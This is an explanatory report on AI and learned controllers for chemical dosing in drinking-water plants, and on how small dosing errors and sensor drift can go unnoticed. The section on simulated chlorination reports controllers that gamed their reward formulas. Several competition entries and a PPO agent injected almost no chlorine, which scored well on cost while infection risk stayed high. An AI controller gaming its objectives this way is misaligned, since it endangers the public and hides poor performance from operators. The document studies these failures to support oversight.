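# Slow chemical-dosing errors in AI-controlled water treatment

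## How a plant treats water and controls its chemical doses

Plants that draw drinking water from rivers, lakes and reservoirs add chemicals to it continuously: a coagulant to clump fine dirt, a disinfectant to kill germs, usually something to adjust the acidity, and in some places fluoride to protect teeth. The right dose of each changes with rain, season and temperature. Operators have traditionally worked out doses from charts and bench tests, but at some plants software trained on past data now recommends the dose or sets it directly. The *Australian Drinking Water Guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), list both underdosing and overdosing among the risks of adding any chemical to drinking water. Large errors tend to show quickly but small ones may not, which raises the question of whether software could dose a town's water slightly wrongly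 for months without anyone noticing.

### The treatment steps and what each chemical does

*How Water Treatment Works*, a public guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the usual order of treatment as coagulation, flocculation, sedimentation, filtration and disinfection, with pH (acidity) and fluoride commonly adjusted last.

A coagulant is a chemical, usually an aluminium or iron salt, that makes fine particles clump so that the plant can settle and filter them out. The plant adds it where the water is turbulent, and it spreads within seconds. Gentle mixing then lets the particles gather into larger clumps, called flocs, which sink in a settling tank. Filters of sand or similar material catch most of what is left. The UK Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Treatment processes* (2020) says that coagulation can also remove many protozoa, bacteria and viruses, and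 lists the need for accurate dosing among the drawbacks of coagulation for small supplies.

Too little coagulant leaves fine particles in the water, and some of them, including microbes, pass through the filters. Plants check for this by measuring turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Lusardi and Consonery (1999), in *Factors affecting filtered water turbidity*, compared 75 filtration plants in Pennsylvania by the turbidity that each plant's finished water stayed below 95 per cent of the time. Over the year, this figure averaged 0.2 NTU at the 33 plants that used alum, an aluminium coagulant, and 0.8 NTU at the three that used no coagulant. Three plants are a small sample, and using no coagulant is the extreme case of underdosing, but the difference is in the expected direction. Underdosing also leaves more natural organic matter to react with chlorine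 later.

Too much coagulant puts dissolved metal into the finished water. It also makes the water more acidic, which can push the pH out of the range in which coagulants work well (roughly 6.5 to 7.5 for aluminium salts in lowland rivers). *Advice Note No. 15* (2014), from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, treats the raised aluminium readings found in Irish supplies as a sign that the plant is working badly and that something worse may be getting through, rather than as a health concern in themselves. The same note describes slower damage from polymers, which many plants add after the coagulant to strengthen the flocs. An overdose can gradually bind the filter material together, which shows up as a slow rise in the pressure lost across a freshly cleaned filter.

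Chlorine is the most commonly used disinfectant. Reactions with substances such as ammonia consume some of the chlorine a plant adds almost at once, and reactions with organic matter gradually consume more. Engineers call this loss the chlorine demand. The residual is the concentration of chlorine that remains, and NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point* stresses that the residual determines how well chlorination works. A dose that was right can therefore become too small after a storm washes more organic matter into the river.

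With too little chlorine, bacteria and viruses survive treatment and nothing protects the water in the pipes. NHMRC warns that even short periods of poor chlorination can be a serious risk to public health. Too much chlorine leads to complaints about taste and smell, according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Chlorine disinfection*. It also increases disinfection by-products, which form when a disinfectant reacts with organic matter, and some of these are harmful over years. Extra chlorine cannot always make up for faulty coagulation. At concentrations safe to drink, chlorine does not inactivate the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, so a plant without ultraviolet treatment or something equivalent depends on its flocs and filters to remove the parasite.

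Corrosion control means adjusting the water's chemistry so that it does not dissolve lead and copper from pipes. The Irish EPA's *Water Treatment Manual* on disinfection (2011) describes the usual method, which is to raise the pH with lime, sodium carbonate or sodium hydroxide until a thin layer of calcium carbonate forms inside lead pipes. This typically happens at a pH between 7.0 and 8.3, depending on the water. With too little alkali, the water can still dissolve metal. Too much weakens the chlorine, because hypochlorous acid, the stronger form of dissolved chlorine, rapidly gives way to a weaker form as the pH rises from 7 to 8. A higher pH also favours the formation of trihalomethanes, a common group of by-products. An error in dosing one chemical can therefore make another less effective, even when the second chemical's dose is correct.

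Plants that add fluoride must keep it within a narrow range, which in Ireland is 0.6 to 0.8 mg/L. Below that range, people lose some of the protection against tooth decay. Too much fluoride over a long period in childhood can mottle the enamel.

### The dosing equation

The dose is the amount of a chemical added per volume of water, in milligrams per litre (mg/L). It depends on three quantities:

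dose = feed rate × solution strength ÷ water flow

In a plant that treats 500,000 litres of water an hour, a pump might add 5 litres an hour of sodium hypochlorite solution, a liquid form of chlorine. If each litre of the solution contains 150,000 mg of chlorine, the dose is 5 × 150,000 ÷ 500,000, or 1.5 mg/L.

An error in any of the three quantities causes an error in the dose. Gas bubbles in the suction line can make a pump deliver less than its setting. If a flow meter reads low, a pump that follows it feeds too little. Solution strength is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because hypochlorite decays in the storage tank. According to suppliers' figures in EPA's disinfection manual, a 15 per cent solution kept in the dark at 20 °C falls to 13 per cent after 20 days and to 10 per cent after 100. In the example, the same proportional loss would lower the dose from 1.5 mg/L to 1.3 and then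 to 1.0, even with the pump running at its correct speed. The Drinking Water Inspectorate advises owners of private supplies to take no more than a month's stock at a time.

### Disinfection as concentration multiplied by time

Chlorine needs time to kill germs, so engineers measure exposure as CT, the residual chlorine concentration in mg/L multiplied by the contact time in minutes. A residual of 0.5 mg/L held for 30 minutes gives a CT of 15 mg·min/L, as does 0.3 mg/L held for 50 minutes. The New South Wales health department's *Critical Control Points for Drinking Water Management Systems* (2018) sets a minimum CT of 15 mg·min/L for germs that chlorine kills readily, and 30 where the amoeba *Naegleria fowleri* is a danger. The CT needed for a given germ also varies with temperature and pH.

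The contact time is shorter than the tank's volume divided by the flow, because some of the water takes a short cut from inlet to outlet. Designers allow for this by multiplying that figure by a factor. The Irish manual, following US guidance, uses 0.1 for a tank without baffles, 0.5 for an average arrangement of baffles and 0.7 for a very good one. A tank with an average arrangement that holds an hour's flow therefore counts as 30 minutes of contact time.

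Suppose that the plant in the example has such a tank, and that reactions use up 0.7 mg/L of chlorine by the time the water leaves it. Fresh hypochlorite then gives a residual of 0.8 mg/L and a CT of 24. After 20 days the residual is 0.6 mg/L and the CT is 18. The dose has fallen by 13 per cent and the CT by 25 per cent, because the chlorine demand takes its full share first and the whole loss falls on the residual. Yet 18 is still above the limit of 15. By day 100 the CT would be 9. (A plant that corrects its chlorine feed from a measured residual would have raised the feed long before that.)

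### The layers of control

Changing a dose involves several pieces of equipment and a person. Sensors measure flow, turbidity, pH, residual and sometimes ultraviolet absorption, which rises with dissolved organic matter. Metering pumps deliver the chemicals. A typical coagulant pump speeds up as more water flows through the plant, and the length of each stroke sets the dose.

A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, repeatedly reads the sensors and commands the pumps according to fixed rules. The supervisory system (SCADA) above it gathers readings from the whole site, displays and stores them, and raises alarms. The operator watches the screen, tests water by hand and enters setpoints, the values that controllers must hold. An algorithm that calculates doses may run inside the supervisory system or on a separate computer. A learned controller, software that sets or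 recommends a dose using a model fitted to data, typically takes over the job of supplying the dose value.

EPA's advice note also recommends a selector switch that lets the operator set the coagulant pump by hand. Lusardi and Consonery concluded that operators' skill and attention probably mattered more to turbidity than most features of a plant's design, which had little statistical connection with it.

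### Feed-forward, feedback and dead time

Feed-forward control sets the dose from measurements of the incoming water and its flow. In its simplest form it keeps the dose constant while the flow goes up and down, and Liu and Ratnaweera (2016), in *Improvement of multi-parameter-based feed-forward coagulant dosing control systems with feed-back functionalities*, note that coagulant dosing often goes no further than that. A fuller version brings in the quality of the water. The Irish advice note shows how to derive one from jar tests, bench trials in which a technician treats several jars of raw water with different doses and looks for the one that works best. Its example, fitted to simulated results, is

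coagulant dose = 0.50 + 0.05 × colour + 0.01 × turbidity

so that water with a colour of 15 and a turbidity of 5 calls for 1.3 mg/L. The equation responds as soon as the river changes. But nothing in it depends on how the treated water turned out, and if the coefficients stop suiting the river, the dose stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

The same note recommends a check on the dosing equipment. The plant works out the delivered dose from the measured flows of coagulant and water, compares it with the dose calculated by the equation, and raises an alarm if the two differ markedly, for example by 20 per cent. This would detect a failing pump but not a faulty equation, because the delivered dose would still match the incorrect calculated dose.

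Feedback control adjusts the dose according to a measurement taken after the chemical has been added. It works well for chlorination. The operator enters a setpoint for the chlorine residual, an analyser measures the residual downstream, and the controller feeds more chlorine when the reading is low and less when it is high. According to the Irish disinfection manual, most plants combine the two methods, adjusting the feed to the flow and using feedback from the residual to correct any remaining error. The combination can compensate for gradual decay of the hypochlorite, as long as the analyser is accurate.

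Coagulation is difficult to control because of dead time, the delay between a change in dose and the first sign of its effect at the sensor. *State of the Art of Online Monitoring and Control of the Coagulation Process* (Ratnaweera and Fettig, 2015) distinguishes between feedback from freshly dosed water and feedback from finished water, and the choice between them is largely about delay. A streaming current detector can sample the water 2 to 5 minutes after dosing and track the electrical charge on the particles, which the coagulant alters. However, its reading also changes with pH and dissolved salts, and the best setpoint may shift with the seasons or an algal bloom. Turbidity after the filters is a much more direct measure of treatment quality, but the water has to pass through the settling tank and the filter first. A controller that corrects the dose again before the effect of its previous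 correction reaches the sensor will overshoot, reverse and overshoot the other way, which engineers call hunting.

For this reason, the Irish EPA reports poor experience with automatic correction of coagulant doses from treated-water readings, and says that operators generally make the correction by hand. Liu (2016), in a thesis on coagulant control, is more hopeful and considers adding feedback from outlet turbidity to a feed-forward model critical to improving such systems. The delay remains in either case. Bennett (2026), whose company deploys machine learning for coagulation, told a conference in September 2026 that the full effects of a dosing decision take hours, and in some cases days, to appear. He has a product to promote, but his claim is consistent with the Irish experience. Until those effects appear, the dose depends on the feed-forward calculation and on whoever is checking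 it.

### Sudden overdoses and slow dosing errors

The advice note suggests sizing a coagulant pump under feedback control at about four times the normal requirement. If such a pump jammed at full output, the dose could roughly quadruple. The pH of the dosed water would drop within minutes and set off a pH alarm. If a chlorine pump stopped altogether, the measured chlorine residual would collapse nearly as fast.

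A slow dosing error is a small departure from the right dose that persists or gradually grows while staying within the normal alarm limits. The 20-day-old hypochlorite causes such an error at a plant that doesn't use feedback from the residual. The resulting residual of 0.6 mg/L still meets the minimum of 0.5 mg/L at the end of the contact time that van der Wald calls for in *Water Treatment*.

High and low alarms suit sudden dosing errors because of how plants choose the limits. NSW Health describes three values for each critical step: a target, an adjustment limit at which staff should act, and a critical limit beyond which the safety of the water is no longer assured. NHMRC's *A1.7 Critical control points* defines failure as passing the critical limit, not missing the target. Some gap between target and limit is unavoidable because flow, temperature and raw water all vary, and an alarm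 set close to the target would sound so often that operators would learn to ignore it. A slow dosing error can stay within that gap indefinitely without setting off an alarm.

Plants also judge their readings over short periods. LASNTG's *The Provision of Safe Drinking Water Coagulation Control* (2024), training material for Irish water staff, allows no filter to stay above 0.5 NTU for 3 minutes or above 0.3 NTU for 15 minutes. Its stricter test is 0.1 NTU for 95 per cent of each filter cycle, but the count restarts with each cycle, when the filter is cleaned. A filter whose typical reading crept from 0.05 to 0.08 NTU over a season could pass all three tests.

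Comparing this month's readings with last month's would reveal that creep, but not an error that stays constant. If someone enters a coefficient slightly wrong on the first day, the dose is off by a steady amount from then on and the charts stay flat. Finding such an error requires a measurement that does not depend on the controller or its sensors, such as a fresh jar test or a grab sample, which someone takes by hand and tests separately from the online instruments.

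## What AI systems now decide about dosing

Who sets the dose affects who might notice an error. Some current products only calculate a dose, and an operator decides whether to use it. Others change the setpoint themselves within guardrails, which are fixed limits on the doses a learned controller may set. At the most automated plants, the software sends dose settings to the pumps every few minutes while staff watch the results. Most published figures on these systems concern savings in chemicals and labour, and few concern water quality.

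### Advice to the operator

Usalco, a US supplier of treatment chemicals, sells advisory software. According to WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization*, its Decision Blue platform includes Virtual Jar, which lets operators try out a dose in software before changing it at the plant, and Corrosion Sentry, which monitors corrosion control. Usalco calls this "human-in-the-loop" decision support, meaning that it assists operators rather than replacing them. Unlike a real jar test, Virtual Jar calculates its answer from a model, so it can't serve as an independent check on another model.

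The Safe Water Optimization Tool (SWOT) recommends chlorine levels for refugee camps and similar settlements, based on measurements that staff take on site. York University, whose researchers helped develop it, reports that households following its guidance had safe water 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent under the universal guideline that aid agencies otherwise use. These figures come from the tool's developers, and a camp's water supply is much simpler than a city's. But unlike the published results for large plants, the figures describe the water in people's homes.

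### Setpoints within guardrails

A company called RLCore sells software that changes setpoints itself. Its product, RLTune, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward over time. For coagulant dosing, the inputs might be the flow, turbidity and temperature of the raw water, and the action a small change in the dose. The reward would be a formula, written by the designers, that subtracts points for the cost of chemicals and for cloudy treated water. Training adjusts the program to make this sum as large as possible on average:

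total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the first and second steps, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of γ matters in water treatment because of dead time. Suppose that the program acts every five minutes and that a cut in coagulant takes three hours, or 36 steps, to show up as turbidity. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for cloudy water still counts for 70 per cent of its full value. With γ at 0.9 it counts for about 2 per cent, while the saving on coagulant counts in full, and the program could learn to underdose. (These numbers are illustrative and not RLCore's.)

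WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes RLTune, RLCore's tool, which runs on top of a plant's existing control system. RLTune first learns from past plant data, usually a year or two's worth, in what chief executive Ganesh Rao calls a warm-up phase. It then keeps learning from the sensors as it runs. Martha White, the chief technology officer, says the advantage is fine control, because people "can't sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes".

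At that pace, the system would make 288 adjustments a day. A downward drift in the dose of 1 per cent a week would be spread over about 2,000 adjustments, none of which would have to look unusual. When a product only gives advice, a person enters each change and has at least one chance to question it.

RLCore lets operators take manual control at any time. Rao gives the example of an operator who knows that a football game will raise demand, when the software has no information about the game. White adds that the software does not learn directly from these manual interventions. Operators' habits influence it only indirectly, through the historical data, so it may repeat a poor dose even after an operator has overridden it.

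RL Core's published example is a drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, that filters water through very fine membranes. Operators there used to adjust the coagulant dose by hand. The company's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes software that now changes the coagulant setpoint on its own, within guardrails that the operators manage. The company says the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. It calls this a 95 per cent improvement, although the two figures give 92 per cent.

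### How K-water's system sets a dose

K-water, South Korea's state water corporation, has gone furthest towards automatic dosing among the utilities described here. It developed its system at Hwaseong, a plant that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. Under the older practice, operators set doses by hand from laboratory tests and reference tables, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025).

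The software first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, pH, turbidity and electrical conductivity, which rises with dissolved salts. It uses clustering, which groups similar past readings and assigns each new reading to the group it fits best. Shin names four types: normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae.

A model for that type of water then predicts the dose, which K-water calls the injection rate. Some models are linear regressions, which have the same form as the Irish equation for coagulant but with coefficients fitted to past data. Others are non-linear, so the effect of turbidity, for example, can depend on temperature. K-water's methods include k-nearest neighbours, which averages the values from the most similar past occasions, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For coagulant, the inputs are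 the raw water's flow, turbidity, conductivity and temperature, and the settled water's turbidity.

The system automatically sets the dosing equipment to the predicted rate. It then monitors the water quality and corrects the dose, so it combines feed-forward and feedback control. Chlorine dosing works similarly. The plant can add chlorine at three stages, and the software calculates the rate from the residuals measured during mixing and settling, the current chlorine feed, the temperature and a prediction of how much chlorine will evaporate. The system covers eight processes, including filtration and ozone treatment.

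K-water's models run every one to five minutes. That speeds up the response to a muddy river but does nothing to shorten the dead time in the settling tank. In the meantime the dose rests mainly on the sorting and the regression, both of which depend on between one and three years of past data. A reading sorted into the wrong type would go to a model fitted to different water. (The ways in which learned models go wrong come later.)

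People have some part in these decisions, but accounts differ on how large it is. After several Asian utilities visited in October 2024, Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) recorded that human involvement in the calculated injection rates was minimal. The plant had 25 employees, working in teams of four. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025), whose leaders also visited, describes AI as running major processes there, including chemical dosing. But 아시아투데이's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, a newspaper report on K-water's plans to use inspection robots, says that the AI functions currently assist people and that K-water hopes to reach fully autonomous operation within four years.

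K-water's scale of autonomy may explain part of the difference. Its August 2022 strategy has three levels: initial, advanced and full autonomous operation. In May 2026, 아시아투데이's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…'AI 정수장' 물관리 판 바꾼다* reported that K-water was still at Level 1. It gave both full autonomy and the introduction of Level 2 as goals for 2030, which are hard to reconcile. Software can evidently set doses automatically at Level 1 while people remain responsible for the plant. None of these accounts specifies how often operators override a dose, which would be a better guide to their role than the name of the level.

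Shin also claims "zero human error" for the system. In a narrow sense this follows from the design, since nobody types in the dose. But people still calibrate the sensors, choose the training data and maintain the pumps, and a mistake in any of these could affect every later dose. The claim also doesn't cover software errors.

### Daejeon, KICT and the spread of automatic dosing

K-water lists 43 metropolitan plants, large works that each supply a wide area, as having the system. The May 2026 report in 아시아투데이 puts the cost of equipping them at 48.1 billion won over five years and says the government is considering AI for more than 400 local plants. K-water made its first overseas sale in April 2026, agreeing to install the system at a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that serves roughly 380,000 households. That contract includes automated chemical dosing, according to The Korea Herald's *K-water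 brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*. The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026) describes a more limited agreement with Austin, Texas, for joint seminars and proof-of-concept projects. It also reports that K-water's proposed international standard has passed a vote on its draft.

The Korean city of Daejeon also developed its own system and put it into full operation at its Wolpyeong plant in May 2025. The system measures the turbidity, pH and temperature of the raw water, then sets the coagulant dose and applies it automatically (*Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, The Asia Business Daily). The city hopes it will make treatment more uniform and reduce sludge.

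The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) announced a different design in December 2025. Seven models predict the coagulant dose once an hour. Before a prediction reaches the plant, the system tests it in a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, and uses the result to set the actual dose. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports KICT's view that this makes the control more reliable. This test should catch a dose that the simulated plant handles badly, but it may miss a slightly wrong one if the twin doesn't match the real plant closely enough. A twin that used the same sensor readings as the models would also share any errors in those readings.

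Busan plans to follow with a plant at Myeongjang where sensors will measure pollution in the raw water and software will adjust the chemicals by itself, according to 서울신문's *스스로 판단하고 운영까지… 부산 상수도 ‘AI 스마트 혁신’* (2026). The city plans to start building the AI infrastructure in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029. One reason is money, as the city sold water in 2025 for 85 per cent of what it cost to produce. The other is that experienced waterworks staff are retiring faster than the city can replace them, which could also leave fewer people able to recognise a wrong dose.

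### Savings and water quality in live operation

The following figures come from treating real water. The first Hwaseong figure is K-water's own, from a 2019–2020 project that first applied the method to chemical treatment. The second comes from *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study by the Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme.

| System | Effect on chemicals | Figure for treated water |
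|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong, K-water's figure | 4% less | None given |
| Hwaseong, certification case study | 14% less | None given |
| Wolpyeong, Daejeon | About 5% less coagulant, expected | None given |
| KICT demonstration | 6.88% less over 12 weeks | Turbidity of 1 NTU or less |
| Drayton Valley | 13% lower cost, claimed by the vendor | None given |

The case study gives no method for its 14 per cent figure for Hwaseong, while K-water's web page *AI Water Treatment Plant* claims a reduction of "more than 4%" in chemical costs. The two figures may refer to different periods or different sets of chemicals. Blue Dot Network describes its certificate as independent validation of the plant's technological performance, but the results it lists cover power, chemicals, labour, maintenance and carbon, and do not include turbidity or chlorine residual.

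Chemicals are also a smaller part of K-water's savings than the emphasis on dosing suggests. Shin puts the total at $6.79 million a year, with $3.15 million from reduced inspection and $1.94 million from chemicals, an average of about $45,000 for each of the 43 plants. The 아시아투데이 report gives total savings of 9.4 billion won for 2024 and 11 billion won for 2025, including an allowance for avoided industrial accidents.

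Lower chemical use can mean that the software is underdosing or that operators used to overdose. If operators added 30 mg/L of coagulant and the software adds 28.5, the accounts will show a saving of 5 per cent whether the water needs the full 30 or 28.5 was always enough and operators added the rest out of caution. Some of the reported savings may well come from removing that excess. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the treated water across different seasons, preferably for both turbidity and remaining organic matter.

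KICT's demonstration is the only one in the table with such a measurement. It also has some outside support, as the Korea Water Technology Certification Institute issued a performance certificate after a 12-week verification. But if the 1 NTU limit refers to filtered water, it is lenient, because under the Irish training material no filter may stay above 0.3 NTU for 15 minutes. If it refers to water that has yet to reach the filters, the result doesn't show how well the whole process worked. Turbidity could also rise several-fold and stay below 1 NTU, which would leave the reported result unchanged, and 12 weeks is too short to cover a year's changes in a river.

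RL Core says its software at Drayton Valley aims to keep water quality high while reducing chemical costs. The company publishes the cost result and the response time, but not turbidity, how often the water breached a quality limit, or how often operators took over. The plant's membranes would stop many particles that a sand filter might let through, so the result may not apply to conventional plants.

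The closest thing to an outside audit concerns sewage treatment. *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써* (김, 2026), an October 2026 article in a South Korean daily, examined a government programme that had spent more than 60 billion won on "smart" wastewater plants. Government data obtained by a member of parliament showed that the programme had no performance standard and that five of its 17 sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project. Sewage works face different problems from drinking-water plants, and the data covered consumption, not safety. Still, the case shows that results across a programme's sites can be more mixed than the examples developers choose to publish.

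### Simulated control of chlorine

Researchers can test riskier controllers in simulation, where a bad dose harms nobody. They can also measure things that a real utility could hardly observe, such as infection risk across a whole town. This work has so far covered chlorine boosters, which add disinfectant to water already in the pipes, not the main dose at the treatment plant.

The largest shared test was a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. IJCAI's *Competitions and Challenges* (2025) describes the task as controlling chlorine during sewage contamination in a simulated network. According to the organisers' results page, WaterFutures' *1st AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge @ IJCAI-2025*, each controller received readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow sensors and set the chlorine injections at five points. The organisers tested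 it on a simulated year that the teams had not seen. They scored the amount of chlorine used, the smoothness of the injections, departures from the permitted chlorine range, how unevenly those departures were spread across locations, and the risk of infection. Lower scores were better on all five.

Two of the five scored entries injected no chlorine at all. The simulated water already contained some chlorine when it entered the network. These two entries got perfect scores for cost and smoothness, and an infection-risk score of 9.085. A third entry injected very little and had an infection-risk score of 9.082. The most effective entry reduced the infection-risk score to 6.656, 27 per cent lower than with no injection, and reduced departures from the chlorine range by 40 per cent. It used far more chlorine than any other entry.

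A report by one group of entrants shows how a reward formula can push a controller towards inaction. Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, used only two of the five objectives, the chlorine range and cost. Their reward at each step was

reward = −10 × average of [excess above 0.4 + 5 × shortfall below 0.2] + 5 × share of points in range − 0.1 × total injection

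with chlorine in mg/L. A shortfall costs five times as much as an equal excess, which seems a sensible way to guard against underdosing. But consider a network where every point stands at 0.1 mg/L. The first two terms add up to −5. If the controller brought every point into range they would add up to +5, a gain of 10, and the last term would cancel that gain as soon as the total injection exceeded 100. If the formula counts injections in the simulator's own units, which allow up to 10,000 at each station, useful doses could easily cost more than they earned. The group had deliberately given cost a low weight. Even so, its solutions differed so little in keeping chlorine within range that it concluded there had been "little, if any learning".

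Some of the same researchers used a more elaborate method in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026). EPANET, a standard simulator of water networks, is accurate but too slow for training, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. They used this faster substitute to evolve 350 small neural controllers over 100 generations, selecting good ones and producing altered copies and combinations of them. They tested the best in EPANET itself and used the new data to improve the substitute.

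Their selection process used four objectives: staying within the chlorine range, keeping concentrations even, injecting smoothly and keeping costs low. They left out infection risk because it depends on random contamination events, and measured it only at the end. The most successful version introduced the objectives gradually instead of all at once. The comparison below comes from a simulated three-day period that was not used in training. PPO is a common reinforcement-learning method.

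| Controller | Departures from chlorine range | Chlorine injected | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.3 mg/L at each station | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| Random, up to 10,000 mg/L | 16.673 | 21,650,000 | 0.106 |
| PPO | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, with gradual objectives | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

The evolved controller achieved nearly the same infection risk as constant injection at 250 mg/L, with less than half the chlorine. Compared with constant injection at 0.3 mg/L, it reduced the infection risk by 30 per cent but departed four times as far from the permitted range. Cognizant, which employs some of the researchers, says in *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) that the method found strategies that "maintained safe chlorine levels". In the table, however, each reduction in infection risk comes with more chlorine outside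 the range. An operator would need to decide how large a departure from the range to accept for a lower infection risk.

PPO again ended up injecting almost nothing, as did a version of the evolved controller trained on a single reward that combined all the objectives. Monsia and colleagues suspect that the combined reward was too noisy to learn from. They also tried introducing the objectives in different orders. One order scored better than their preferred version on all four training objectives but left infection risk at 5.14, almost the same as with the minimal constant dose. Good scores on cost, smoothness and the chlorine range can therefore coincide with poor protection. Operators at a real plant could easily miss this because they have no direct reading of infection risk.

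The runs lasted only three days, which is long enough to show how a controller reacts to sudden contamination but far too short to expose a slow dosing error. The researchers list the lack of simulations over months or years among the limitations. The competition's simulated year was long enough in principle, but its organisers designed it around contamination events and varying demand, not instruments that gradually lose accuracy.

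### Language models around the plant

Language models have begun to appear in waterworks too, mainly for tasks related to dosing rather than for dosing itself. *K-water AI-first Strategy* (Park, 2025) sets out plans for a conversational system that answers staff questions using the corporation's accumulated knowledge. It also calls for gradually expanding unmanned operation using sensors and automatic control. In October 2025 K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI, stating its aims but reporting no results. The collaboration covers language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation, with a focus on flood risk and stormwater, according to *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (Bluefield Research, 2025).

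Busan uses a platform that divides incident response among several AI programs. According to 서울신문, one program detects signs of trouble, another proposes a response, and others check the legal and administrative requirements and inform the staff member in charge. People carry out the response.

Gwangju's waterworks has a forecasting system that is more directly linked to chemical use. A researcher there built it in May 2026 by "vibe coding", describing the program in ordinary language and having an AI model write the code. According to 조, in *전남광주통합특별시, AI로 수질 이상 미리 잡는다*, the system warns staff of likely water-quality problems up to 30 days ahead. It also calculates how much chlorine the water will consume, using weights for manganese, algae and other factors. The waterworks expects this calculation to save about 12 million won a year in chemicals. Staff remain responsible for acting on the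 system's output. If one of the weights were slightly wrong and staff relied on the calculation, the chlorine dose would be off in the same direction whenever that factor was present, and the plant's equipment would show no fault.

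## How a faulty sensor produces a dosing error that the controls hide

A dose can also be wrong because of a faulty measurement, even when the formula behind it is right. Chlorine, pH and turbidity instruments stay in the water for months and can slowly lose accuracy. An instrument's bias is the difference between its reading and the true value, and sensor drift is a gradual growth in that bias. If the instrument only feeds a display, drift appears as a reading that wanders from its usual value. But if a controller adjusts the dose to hold the reading steady, drift moves the true value instead and the display looks normal.

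### How online instruments lose accuracy

Many online chlorine analysers are amperometric. Chlorine passes through a thin membrane and reacts at an electrode, producing a small current that the instrument converts into a concentration. Anything that slows the chlorine on its way to the electrode lowers the reading. According to *HaloSense Hints and Tips*, a note from the manufacturer Process Instruments, chlorine crosses the membrane faster than still water can replace it, so a sensor with no sample flow reads low. A blocked sample line can therefore make the chlorine concentration appear lower than it is.

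These analysers need a lot of maintenance. Training slides from the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador (2019) recommend calibrating the chlorine reading of one common model daily, checking its strainer monthly and topping up its electrolyte regularly. Other models consume a reagent that expires. With this kind of maintenance, an analyser in clean water may stay accurate for months.

Compton Durville, a Wessex Water treatment works in England, draws iron-rich water from boreholes. In October 2025 the company installed a second chlorine monitor beside the membrane sensor that controlled the dose. Water Online's *Your Chlorine Sensor Is Lying to You* gives the results for 65 days and 73 operating cycles. Iron deposits made the controlling sensor read progressively lower, so the controller added chlorine that the water did not need. The displayed residual stayed at its setpoint while the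 actual residual rose by about 10 per cent over each cycle. By mid-cycle the plant was routinely overdosing by 5 to 6 per cent. Operators recalibrated the sensor on weekday mornings but not at weekends, when the fouling built up 20 per cent faster.

That account comes from a white paper promoting the second monitor, which was also the reference used to judge the first. WaterWorld's *Amperometric vs. Colorimetric Methods for On-line Measurement of Chlorine* reports that iron has little effect on amperometric sensors, and that the substances most likely to foul their membranes are uncommon in drinking water. Both accounts may be right, since iron could clog the membrane without disturbing the reaction at the electrode, but Compton Durville is probably not a typical site.

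The pH probe produces a voltage that changes by about 59 millivolts per pH unit, measured against a reference electrode. CORDIS's *Autonomous, self-calibrating pH sensor for water resource networks*, a page from the European Union's research information service, attributes the decline in reliability over time to drift in the reference electrode. In *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018) exposed 12 sensors of five types to treated urine over two years and tested them 47 times in solutions of known pH. Three of the types lasted the full two years. After one year without calibration, sensors of the best of these types could read 7.4 when the true pH was 7.0, and sensors of the other two could read 8.3. This is a drift of roughly 0.03 and 0.1 pH units a month, respectively. Drift at a waterworks should be slower, because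 treated urine is much harsher than drinking water.

A pH error can also cause a chlorine error. WaterWorld's *Amperometric Probes or DPD Analyzers* explains that amperometric sensors detect only hypochlorous acid, the stronger form of dissolved chlorine. Many analysers use a pH reading to calculate the rest. If the true pH is 7.0 but the probe reads 7.4, about 76 per cent of the chlorine is hypochlorous acid, but the analyser uses a figure of 56 per cent and reports 36 per cent more chlorine than is present. These figures take 7.5 as the pH at which the two forms are equal. A controller with a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L would then hold the true residual at 0.73 mg/L. Analysers that first bring the sample to a fixed pH avoid this error.

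The direction of a bias therefore matters as much as its size. A fouled membrane reads low and leads to overdosing, while a pH probe that reads high can lead to underdosing. Poor calibration can cause either error. For example, if manganese makes the hand test read high, staff who adjust the analyser to match the test will make the analyser read high too.

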